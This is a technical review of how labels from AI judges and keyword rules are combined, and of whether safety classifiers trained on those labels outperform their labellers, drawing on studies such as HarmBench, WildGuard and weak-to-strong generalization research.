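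A plain majority gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. A label model tries to find out which is which without any true labels. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, alternates between two estimates:

1. Start with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and count how often each source says "harmful" on harmful items and on benign ones. Count how common harmful items are as well.
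3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to the sources that now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is reliable. The reason is easiest to see with three sources that are each equally accurate on harmful and benign items and make independent errors. Two sources with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This can be rearranged as

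2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three sources form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose sources A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If a is a pair's agreement rate, then 2a − 1 is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. If p is A's accuracy, then (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

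However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so the votes fit equally well if A is right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* that no method can do better than guessing without some assumption about the quality of the sources. They assume that most sources are better than random on each class.

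Once the accuracies are known, each vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the source's accuracy. The weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. If A labels an item "benign" while B and C label it "harmful", the combined weight of B and C slightly exceeds A's. When harmful and benign items are equally common, the probability of harm is 51%. A majority vote would record only "harmful", but a student can train on the probability, which preserves the uncertainty.

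Data programming applies the same idea to any mix of rules, models and people. The developer writes each source as a small program called a labelling function. Zhang and colleagues note that these functions often depend on one another. For example, two keyword rules may share half their words. Some label models try to infer these dependencies or let the developer declare them, while others assume that the sources are independent once the true label is fixed.

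Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that items fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine judges' ratings, shows that the model is misspecified when the underlying quality is continuous, as the severity of harm arguably is.

### When the judges share their errors

The equations above give badly wrong estimates if two of the sources are copies. For example, if A and B are the same judge under two names, right on 80% of items, and C is an independent judge that is right on 90%, then A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 74% of items. The equations then give 100% accuracy for A and B and 74% for C, so the label model ranks the best source last.

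Different AI judges may have learned from similar data and share blind spots. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous on several of the 100 requests but consistently disagreed with the human labels. A label model given only these votes would treat the agreement as a sign of reliability. The judges' average scores also had no clear relation to the human ratings.

They then checked how often each judge was right on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge should have done about as well on these responses as it did overall. But the three judges that scored between 51% and 59% overall were right on only 17% to 30% of them.

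This rules out errors that are independent across the whole set, as in the three-judge example, but doesn't quite rule out Dawid and Skene's weaker assumption that errors are independent among harmful items and among benign items separately. For example, four judges could each flag 90% of harmful responses and 80% of benign ones, and otherwise err independently. On a balanced set, each would be 55% accurate. When three of them were wrong, the response would nearly always be benign, so the fourth would be right only about 20% of the time, which is within the range the study found.

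A shared habit of over-flagging could therefore explain the drop. Dawid and Skene's method can represent this because it keeps separate error rates for the two classes, but the method wouldn't help much. Even with the exact error rates, the best rule is to call a response harmful only when all four judges flag it, which is right just 62% of the time. Such judges also violate Wu and colleagues' assumption, because they are worse than random on benign items.

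Newer and stronger judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 71% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 80% of the time, but it was right 68% of the time.

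The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. For n judges with average correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For this panel, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 on another dataset, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and doesn't directly predict the majority's accuracy.

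Choosing judges of different strengths helped somewhat. Frontier models and small open models shared fewer errors with each other than with models in their own group. A mixed panel of eleven judges, whose individual accuracy averaged 67%, reached 71.3% by majority vote on the safety pairs. That is about equal to the average of the three frontier judges, and on 300 pairs a difference of three points could be chance.

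*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a label model could recover the accuracy a majority vote loses when judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the reference labels. On the main dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the same judges voted independently. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated majorities on any of the four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. The judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine agreed. The task isn't safety, and the sample deliberately included many items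 on which people disagree, so the gap may be smaller on clearer material.

Low agreement doesn't make a panel independent either. The seven safety judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* had a kappa of only about 0.23, but they differed systematically by type.

Some label models try to account for dependence between judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, so that agreement between similar judges counts for less. They prove that when dependence is strong enough, a method that ignores it can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added, while one that models it correctly approaches perfect accuracy. Their method did better than the classical ones on three real tasks, including judging toxicity with six language models.

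Comparing the judges' votes can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes in the same way, because the votes look the same as if the judges were right. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors they share. They also used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate voting rules, and the plain majority won on all eight.

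## Have students beaten their labellers on human labels?

Most students score close to their labellers, but not clearly above them, when both are tested on the same human-labelled items. Some score higher, usually by a small margin, but these students tend to have benefited from something other than the labeller's labels.

### A test outside safety

In one of the cleanest comparisons, the social science paper *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) used 14 text-classification tasks from published research, such as finding references to immigration in American political speeches. For each task, GPT-4 labelled 1,000 texts, and the researchers trained several small models on those labels. They then scored GPT-4 and the small models on another 1,000 texts per task, using labels from the original studies' annotators. Those labels were in password-protected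 archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them during training.

GPT-4's median F1 across the tasks was 0.592. The best of the three main students, a BERT model with about 110 million parameters, had a median of 0.586, and the other two had 0.54 and 0.42. Students may have beaten GPT-4 on individual tasks, but these medians are not evidence that they were generally better.

Like GPT-4, the student also flagged too much. GPT-4 had a median recall of 0.80 and precision of 0.51, and BERT trained on its labels had a recall of about 0.75 and a precision of 0.50. When the same model learned from 1,000 human labels instead, it flagged too little, with a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.71, and its F1 rose to 0.62. The over-flagging therefore came from GPT-4's labels, not from a limit of the small model.

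Random errors mattered much less. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each training text three times and dropped the texts on which its answer changed, about 250 per task. Students trained on the remaining labels did no better, and their average F1 was 0.004 lower. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a student will not correct a bias in its labeller. But GPT-4's labels were still far more useful than a small number of human ones. BERT trained on 250 human labels had a median F1 of only 0.34.

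### HarmBench's classifier

The best-known apparent win in safety belongs to the classifier that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built to decide whether a chatbot's response carries out a harmful request. The student was Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and the labeller was GPT-4. Training went in rounds:

1. Collect 10,000 to 15,000 responses from 10 to 20 chatbots, using templates written by hand.
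2. Have GPT-4 and the current student label each response.
3. Add the responses on which they disagree to a pool of training examples, with GPT-4's labels.
4. Retrain the student on the whole pool, starting again from the original Llama 2.

Over 15 rounds, the student's agreement with GPT-4 rose steadily, and so did its accuracy on about 600 human-labelled responses. By the end, it matched the human labels on 93.2% of those responses, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 69.9% for a search for refusal phrases.

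The student beat the GPT-4 judge, which scored 88.4%, by almost five percentage points, but that judge used a prompt from an earlier project, not the prompts that had labelled the student's training data. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the labelling prompts themselves and tuned them on the same 600 responses until GPT-4 agreed closely with the human labels. GPT-4 would probably have scored higher than 88.4% with those prompts, and the team describes the student's performance as comparable to GPT-4's.

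A second test suggests how much the prompt matters. HarmBench doesn't count a harmful response as a success if it isn't what the request asked for. The team paired requests with harmful responses to other requests, so a judge should reject these pairs. GPT-4 with the older prompt was right on 78.7% of them and the student on 93.4%. The student had learned from a labeller that had been given this rule, which the older prompt may not have included.

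The training method also makes the student unlikely to beat its labeller, GPT-4, by much. The student can only beat GPT-4 where the two disagree, and each round trains it to stop disagreeing.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of responses it had flagged and not flagged. The 93.2% is therefore an average of its accuracy on the two groups, and doesn't show what share of all harmful responses it would catch. On the mostly doubtful attack outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier sometimes did no better than guessing.

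The team also trained a second classifier, from a different base model (Mistral 7B), on half of the same training examples. On the 600 responses the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51. If their errors were independent, about 3.5 responses would be wrong for both (41 × 51 / 600), but 26 were. Both students may have copied these errors from GPT-4. The responses could also be hard for any model, or the human labels could be wrong. Checking GPT-4's own labels on the 26 would help to separate these explanations. (The paper gives the second classifier's agreement with humans as 88.6%, but 51 errors in 600 would make it 91.5%.)

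### WildGuard against GPT-4

Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4 and WildGuard, a student with 7 billion parameters, on human labels for three tasks: judging whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. The training labels GPT-4 produced had matched the human vote most often on whether a response was a refusal (95%) and least often on whether a response was harmful (82%).

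One of the tests used responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models are too cautious with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. WildGuard beat GPT-4 at detecting harmful responses, with an F1 of 0.947 against 0.913. It was worse at detecting refusals, with 0.928 against 0.981, but far better than a keyword detector, which scored 0.710. On WildGuard's own test set, it was slightly ahead of GPT-4 on harmful prompts, slightly behind on harmful responses and further behind on refusals.

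That test set favours GPT-4. After taking the annotators' majority vote, the team ran GPT-4 on the items and inspected by hand those where it disagreed with the vote. Suppose GPT-4 and the student disagree on 100 items and each is right on 50. Suppose also that the annotators got 10 of the 100 wrong, five in each model's favour, so their votes still split 50 to 50. The inspectors look only at the 50 items where the annotators sided with the student. If they correct the five errors there, GPT-4 leads by 55 to 45, because the five errors in its favour remain.

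So the student had a small lead on harmful prompts despite the inspection, and the inspection may partly explain its losses. GPT-4 had another advantage, because the team tried several prompts for it and used the best-performing one.

But the student also had advantages, because not all of its training labels came from GPT-4. When Rao and colleagues retrained it without the 11% of items that annotators had written, its F1 on harmful prompts in their test set fell from 0.889 to 0.868, below GPT-4's 0.879. On public tests of harmful responses, its average fell from 0.824 to 0.764, while GPT-4 averaged 0.820. The removed items contained only prompts, not labelled responses, so the drop on responses suggests that the variety of text mattered as well as the human labels.

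Even without the annotator-written data, the student still beat GPT-4 on jailbreak prompts, with an F1 of 0.845 against 0.816. However, this lead depended on synthetic jailbreaks in the training set, which the team had made by disguising plain requests that were already meant to be harmful or benign. The intended label therefore carried information that GPT-4 lacked when it was given only the disguised version. Without these synthetic jailbreaks, the student's F1 fell to 0.771.

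Results on other public datasets are mixed. On the six that contain both harmful and harmless items, excluding XSTest, WildGuard scored higher than GPT-4 on four and lower on two. Its largest lead, 0.894 against 0.844, was on the test set of Aegis, an earlier version of the Aegis2.0 project. WildGuard had trained on similar text, since its training data included prompts from the collections that make up Aegis's training set. It had also trained on prompts similar to XSTest's, because GPT-4 had written some of the harmless training prompts to fit XSTest's categories.

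### Newer and smaller students

Much smaller models now nearly match GPT-4's 2024 score on WildGuard's test set. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained models on WildGuard's training data, adding labels for the words that make a prompt unsafe. Their largest model, with 304 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.877 on harmful prompts, compared with GPT-4's 0.879. Plain classifiers of similar size reached about 0.87 without the extra labels.

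The same models did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Those with 86 million or 304 million parameters scored between 0.55 and 0.62, while Rao and colleagues reported 0.683 for GPT-4. Plain classifiers trained on ToxicChat's own training data scored about 0.75 to 0.77, so model size wasn't the main problem. WildGuard's training and test sets came from the same generation process, and a student can match its labeller on text like its training data without matching it elsewhere.

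In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then used the labels to train students small enough to run without a graphics processor. They tested Llama Guard 3 and the students on 6,361 separate prompts. The students roughly tied with Llama Guard 3 on adversarial prompts but did worse on a cleaner set. On 600 harmless prompts, the smallest generative student raised false alarms on 3.8%, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3.

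That difference is only about six prompts. The team also overrode some of the labeller's verdicts, for instance on prompts from collections in which every item is harmful, so the students learned from partly corrected labels. On the other hand, the comparison may overstate the labeller's accuracy, because the team chose Llama Guard 3 for scoring best on this same benchmark. Most of the reference labels follow the dataset each prompt came from, so they are closer to heuristic labels than to fresh human judgements. Cruz Filho and colleagues don't claim to have surpassed Llama Guard 3.

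The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a distillation step that filtered out noisy labels and slightly raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average F1, by 0.005 to 0.011. This compares two versions of the student, so it doesn't show whether the student beat its labellers.

Students can also do much worse than already poor labellers. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots each labelled a quarter of more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. Their instructions were to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful. Among 500 comments that people also labelled, the people found 46 hateful ones, and the chatbots missed about 80% of those 46 on average.

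The researchers then trained more than 40 student models on the chatbots' labels. The best reached a macro-F1 for hate of 0.77 when tested against chatbot labels. (Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "hateful" and "not hateful".) On the 500 human-labelled comments, three of the top students scored 0.48 or 0.49, about the same as the 0.48 that a classifier would score by never flagging anything.

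The same students also scored 0.48 or 0.49 against Claude's labels on those 500 comments, so the human labels don't fully explain the drop. The students seem to have learned to label almost every comment "No". The published counts imply a macro-F1 of about 0.63 on the human labels for an average chatbot labeller, so the students missed even the few hateful comments that their labellers caught. Pramanik and colleagues found the same pattern in large and small models.

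### Students of keyword rules

Keyword rules make more errors than a strong language model, which should leave a student more room to improve. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* on eight English datasets unrelated to safety, including news topics and film reviews. Simple rules had labelled most of the training data. They trained students with five methods, from ordinary training to techniques meant to resist labelling errors.

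The students beat the rules on all eight datasets, but only when developers used human labels to choose the final model. A developer normally trains several versions of a model with different settings, stops each at a different point, and picks the version that does best on a validation set. When that set had human labels, every method beat the rules on average. The students barely improved on the rules when the validation labels also came from the rules, and picking a version this way was no better than choosing settings at random.

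Researchers may describe a student as trained on rule labels alone even though they used human labels to choose which version to keep. Zhu and colleagues tested whether those human labels would be more useful for training. A model trained only on the full human-labelled validation sets beat the students in almost every case. On most of the datasets, about 10 human labels per class were enough to beat them.

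They also trained first on the rules' labels and then on the human ones. With 50 human labels per class, the rule labels added less than 1% to performance on six of the eight datasets. Human labels helped most when they differed from the rules' labels. Performance dropped substantially if more than 70% of the human labels matched the rules' labels.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that these datasets were too easy. They repeated the experiment and confirmed that on four of six older datasets, fewer than 200 human labels were enough to match a student trained on both rules and human labels. They then built harder tests, with more classes and more carefully written rules. On two of these, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31, matching the student took more than 1,000 human labels.

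Another of their tests is closer to safety classification because the items of interest are rare. The task was to find unfair clauses in online terms of service, where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class. A law graduate student wrote the rules after looking at 24 examples. A model trained on all the available human validation labels still did about 5% worse than one that had also learned from the rules.

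The two studies measure how many human labels the rules can replace, which varies by task. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also used human labels to decide when to stop training, so their results don't show that a student can beat its rules without human labels.

### Students and models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) repeats the company's remark that classifiers trained on many good labels can beat its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content by reading a policy. OpenAI gives no scores for those classifiers and doesn't say who labelled their data.

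The remark compares a trained classifier with a judge that may have had no part in labelling the classifier's data, so it doesn't show that students beat their labellers. If people supplied the labels, those labels may have contained information that the written policy lacked, such as how experienced reviewers treat borderline cases.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models get fewer than half the items right in one internal test, which gives credit for an item only if the model matches the correct labels under every one of several policies. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as the much larger GPT-5-thinking (43.2%). The models they were trained from scored about 32%, so training for the task helped substantially.

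More recently, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, trained a classifier to detect harms specific to AI companions, such as manipulation and control, using dialogues labelled by Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.683, compared with 0.374 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reading the policy. This doesn't show that the classifier beat its labeller, because gpt-oss-safeguard didn't label the training dialogues. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.95, which would leave a student few errors to correct.

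### How often students win

The table lists the comparisons in which labeller and student can be scored on the same test. It includes HarmFormer, the web filter trained on GPT-4o's labels. Scores are F1 unless otherwise noted.

| Study | What the models had to detect | Labeller | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful responses (agreement with humans) | 88.4%, with a different prompt | 93.2% |
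| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful prompts, own test set | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful responses, own test set | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Refusals, own test set | 0.924 | 0.886 |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Harmful responses, XSTest | 0.913 | 0.947 |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Refusals, XSTest | 0.981 | 0.928 |
| Pangakis and Wolken, 2024 | 14 social-science categories (median) | 0.592 | 0.586 |
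| Mendu and colleagues, 2025 | Harmful short texts | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Islam and Surdeanu, 2026 | Harmful prompts, WildGuard's test set | 0.879, from 2024 | 0.877 |
| Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026 | False alarms on harmless prompts (lower is better) | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Pramanik and colleagues, 2026 | Hateful Bengali comments (macro-F1) | about 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

The student scores higher than the labeller in four rows and lower in five. In the other two, their scores are less than 0.01 apart. Students did best at detecting harm in prompts and responses, where they led by 0.01 and 0.03 in F1. On refusals, which GPT-4 already labelled very accurately, they lost by 0.04 and 0.05. The largest losses were by HarmFormer, which was tested on a kind of text it hadn't trained on, and by the Bengali students, whose labellers had missed most of the hate.

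The labellers in the 2024 rows are now outdated. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.705 for GPT-4, while OpenAI reported 0.829 for gpt-oss-safeguard a year later. Some of that gain probably comes from giving the newer model OpenAI's own policies. A stronger labeller produces better labels but leaves fewer errors for its student to correct, so the students' small leads over GPT-4 may not carry over to students of current models.

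None of the four wins shows that a student learned more than its labeller's labels contained. HarmBench compared its student with a GPT-4 judge that had different instructions, WildGuard learned partly from human and intended labels, and Cruz Filho and colleagues had corrected some of the labels. Pangakis and Wolken and Mendu and colleagues made the fairest comparisons, because their labellers had consistent instructions and their students learned only from the labellers' labels. In both studies the student scored lower than the labeller, though HarmFormer was also tested on unfamiliar text. Students trained on labels from keyword rules did better, beating the rules on all eight of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, but only when human labels were used to help choose the model.

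## Why can a student be right where its labeller was wrong?

Training pushes a student to reproduce every label in its data, including the wrong ones, so it corrects a wrong label only when it fails to fit that label. This depends mostly on whether the labeller's errors follow a pattern the student can learn. If they do, the student is more likely to copy them.

### Errors that follow no pattern

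Suppose a labeller flips each correct label with probability η, whatever the item says. Take a kind of text that is truly harmful with probability p. It ends up with the label "harmful" if it is harmful and the label survives, or if it is benign and the label flips. The probability of this is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

The chance of a "harmful" label is one half when p is one half, and it rises with p as long as η is below one half. So "harmful" is the more common label exactly when the text is more likely harmful than not. A student that learns the more common label for each kind of text will therefore make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. For example, if a kind of text is always harmful and η is 30%, the labeller is right 70% of the time and the student is right every time.

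The student needs more data when labels are wrong more often. Flipping 30% of labels shrinks the gap between the label frequency and one half to 40% of its original size. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the student needs roughly six times as many for borderline kinds of text.

Random errors can still do harm if they mostly go in one direction. Suppose a labeller misses 40% of harmful items at random but never raises a false alarm. If a text has probability p of being harmful, it gets the label "harmful" with probability 0.6p, which exceeds one half only when p is above 83%. With a threshold of 0.5, the student will therefore pass many texts that are probably harmful. It still ranks texts in the right order, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix the problem.

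In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a safety classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled conversations, then retrained it after flipping some labels at random. The table gives the average F1, out of 100, on 13 public test sets with unaltered labels. T5 is an older, smaller model.

| Training labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
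| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.81 points for each 10% of its training labels flipped. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, labels with 30% random flips would score only 70 against the original labels, so LeanGuard was probably much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

We can learn little from this about keyword rules or AI judges, because Na's flips didn't depend on the content of the conversations, so there was no pattern in them for LeanGuard to learn. The original labels came from people and models and presumably had systematic errors, but those errors were present in every row of the table, so the comparison can't show how much they hurt performance.

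In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of error. They trained linear classifiers on features taken from inside a language model as it read science questions. In one test, the labeller used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that labeller's. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than those labels, while students trained on the labeller's labels barely improved on the labeller.

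In a third test, the team randomly flipped some of the labels from one such labeller. The student recovered only roughly the accuracy the labeller had before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

### Errors with correctly labelled neighbours

A keyword rule gives the same text the same label every time, so its errors aren't random, and averaging can't explain how a student improves on it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation based on similarity between items. It distinguishes "pseudolabel correction", where the student is right on items the labeller got wrong, from "coverage expansion", where the student is right on items the labeller left unlabelled.

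As an invented example of coverage expansion, suppose a rule labels a chatbot's response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot help", as compliance if it contains "Here are the steps", and otherwise abstains. Of 1,000 refusals, 600 contain the first phrase. The other 400 are indirect, such as "That isn't something I'd be comfortable with", so the rule abstains and the student never trains on them. But many of them paraphrase one of the 600, and a pretrained language model represents paraphrases similarly, so the student tends to label them as refusals too.

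How well this works depends on how the two groups are connected. Let U be any set of uncovered refusals that the student gets wrong, and let N(U) be the neighbours of U, here its paraphrases. Lang and colleagues' "expansion" condition requires that

P(N(U) | covered and correctly labelled) > c · P(U | uncovered)

for every such set above some minimum size. In words, if the student is wrong on a given share of the uncovered refusals, the neighbours of those refusals must make up at least c times that share of the correctly labelled ones.

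Suppose c is 0.8 and the student always gives neighbours the same label. If it were wrong on 100 of the 400 indirect refusals (25%), it would also be wrong on at least 120 of the 600 direct ones (20%). Those 120 are correctly labelled, so training would count each as a mistake. If the trained student disagrees with only 12 of the 600 labels (2%), it can be wrong on at most 10 of the 400 indirect refusals (2% divided by 0.8, or 2.5%). The full theorem adds terms for wrong labels among the covered items and for neighbours that the student treats differently.

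Pseudolabel correction works the other way round. If the student is right on the correctly labelled items and gives their neighbours the same label, it will also be right on any neighbours that the labeller got wrong. So the correctly labelled items must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Let G be a set of correctly labelled items on which the student is right. The condition is

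P(N(G) | wrongly labelled) > c · P(G | correctly labelled)

Lang and colleagues apply this separately to each true class, such as all the truly harmful items. They assume that the labeller is wrong on a share α of the class, with α below one half, and that the student doesn't disagree with it too often. If the student treats all neighbours alike and disagrees with the labeller on a share d of the items, then

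student's error ≤ d + α − 1.5cα

Without the last term, this is the labeller's error plus the disagreement, the upper limit that counting alone gave earlier. With only two labels, the last term means that the student corrects at least a fraction 3c/4 of the labeller's errors, or at least 75% if c is 1.

They tested the theory on film reviews. The rule marked a review as positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise abstained. The student was a linear classifier using features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

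| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the rule abstained | 16% | 29% |
| Expansion (c) from correctly to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Coverage expansion occurred for both kinds of review, since the student did better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The student corrected the rule only on the negative reviews, where expansion was stronger. A tighter version of the bound predicted this difference. It put the student's error at no more than 5% on negative reviews, below the rule's 11%, and no more than 37% on positive reviews, above the rule's 33%.

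The student's features matter as much as the rule. A student that only counts words could match every label by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It would copy all of the rule's errors and be useless on reviews that contain neither word.

Lang and colleagues tested a single pair of keywords on one dataset, and their search for the worst-connected set of items was approximate. They also had to know which labels were wrong to measure c for pseudolabel correction, so a developer can't check this condition from the labels alone.

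Many safety rules label anything without a keyword as benign instead of abstaining, so every harmful item they miss gets a wrong label. The theory then requires the rule to catch more than half of the harmful items, because when wrong labels outnumber right ones within a class, the similarity between items leads the student to learn the errors. The 31-phrase refusal detector described earlier caught 53 of 94 refusals, so it barely meets this requirement. The chatbots that labelled Bengali comments caught only about 20% of the hateful ones, and the students trained on their labels answered "No" almost every time.

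Whether a student can correct an error also depends on how similar examples are labelled. The "self-harm" rule wrongly flags an article on suicide prevention that uses the term, but correctly labels similar articles that don't. If the training data includes such articles, they may steer the student towards the right answer. But when GPT-4o wrongly marked a report of a hateful incident as toxic, it probably mislabelled similar reports too, leaving the student few correct examples to learn from.

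### What the student learned before it saw the labels

The reason a student treats paraphrases alike is that it has already learned about language from large amounts of text. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied how far such prior knowledge can carry a student past a weak labeller. They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. Each experiment had three steps:

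1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show the best it could do.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student − labeller) / (best possible − labeller)

If the labeller scores 60%, the student 70% and a model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the labeller and that model. A student that copied the labeller perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

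On 22 language tasks, students from the GPT-4 family recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing when the labeller was very small, but sometimes more than 40% when the labeller was closer to them in size. Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. That task is arguably the closest of the three to safety classification, because it also depends on human judgements about responses.

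The students also imitated their labellers' errors. They often agreed with the labeller more than the labeller agreed with the truth, which is only possible if they repeated some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, using correct labels to decide when to stop training recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that choosing the final model required human labels when students were trained on keyword-rule labels.

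Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the label, reduced copying further. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it didn't help in every setting.

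These gains depended on the errors being hard to imitate. When Burns and colleagues added the labeller's answer to the text of every question, the student could match the labels by copying that answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the role of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo families of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. Students based on early versions failed to beat their labellers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the labeller's bias, so pretraining doesn't remove the need for a reasonably good labeller.

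*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines labellers trained on unbalanced data. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a labeller trained on such pictures may rely on the background. Untypical pictures, such as cows in deserts, are called the minority group. In the paper's model, a student with enough labelled examples always beats the labeller if the minority group's share is the same in the labeller's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the labeller however many examples it gets.

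Experiments on four image datasets fitted this pattern. When the labeller had learned from lopsided data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its gain over the labeller. The gain might also shrink if a judge tuned on ordinary prompts labelled a training set full of jailbreaks, but nobody has shown this for safety classifiers. Retraining each student on the examples where it was most confident improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. *Trust Functions* (2026) filters the labels before training instead, using the labeller's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct.

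Most of this work pairs a strong student with a weak labeller, but safety pipelines often do the reverse. HarmFormer's labeller, GPT-4o, had probably learned more about harmful text in pretraining than HarmFormer had. A keyword rule contains no information beyond its word list, so almost any pretrained student has information that the rule lacks. This would help explain why Zhu and colleagues' students beat their rules, while Pangakis and Wolken's did no better than their labeller, GPT-4.

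### Errors that the student can't represent

A student can also avoid a labeller's errors because it has no way to express them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work this out exactly for a linear model that predicts a score from fixed features, such as a single trainable layer on top of a frozen language model. They measure error as the average squared difference from the true score.

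Write the true score as f and the labeller's score as f + e, where e is the labeller's error. Each of these splits into a part that the student can build from its features and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. With unlimited data, the student learns exactly the part of the labeller's score that it can build. If |·|² stands for the average square over all items, then

- labeller's error = |e inside|² + |e outside|²
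- student's error = |e inside|² + |f outside|²
- student's gain = |e outside|² − |f outside|²

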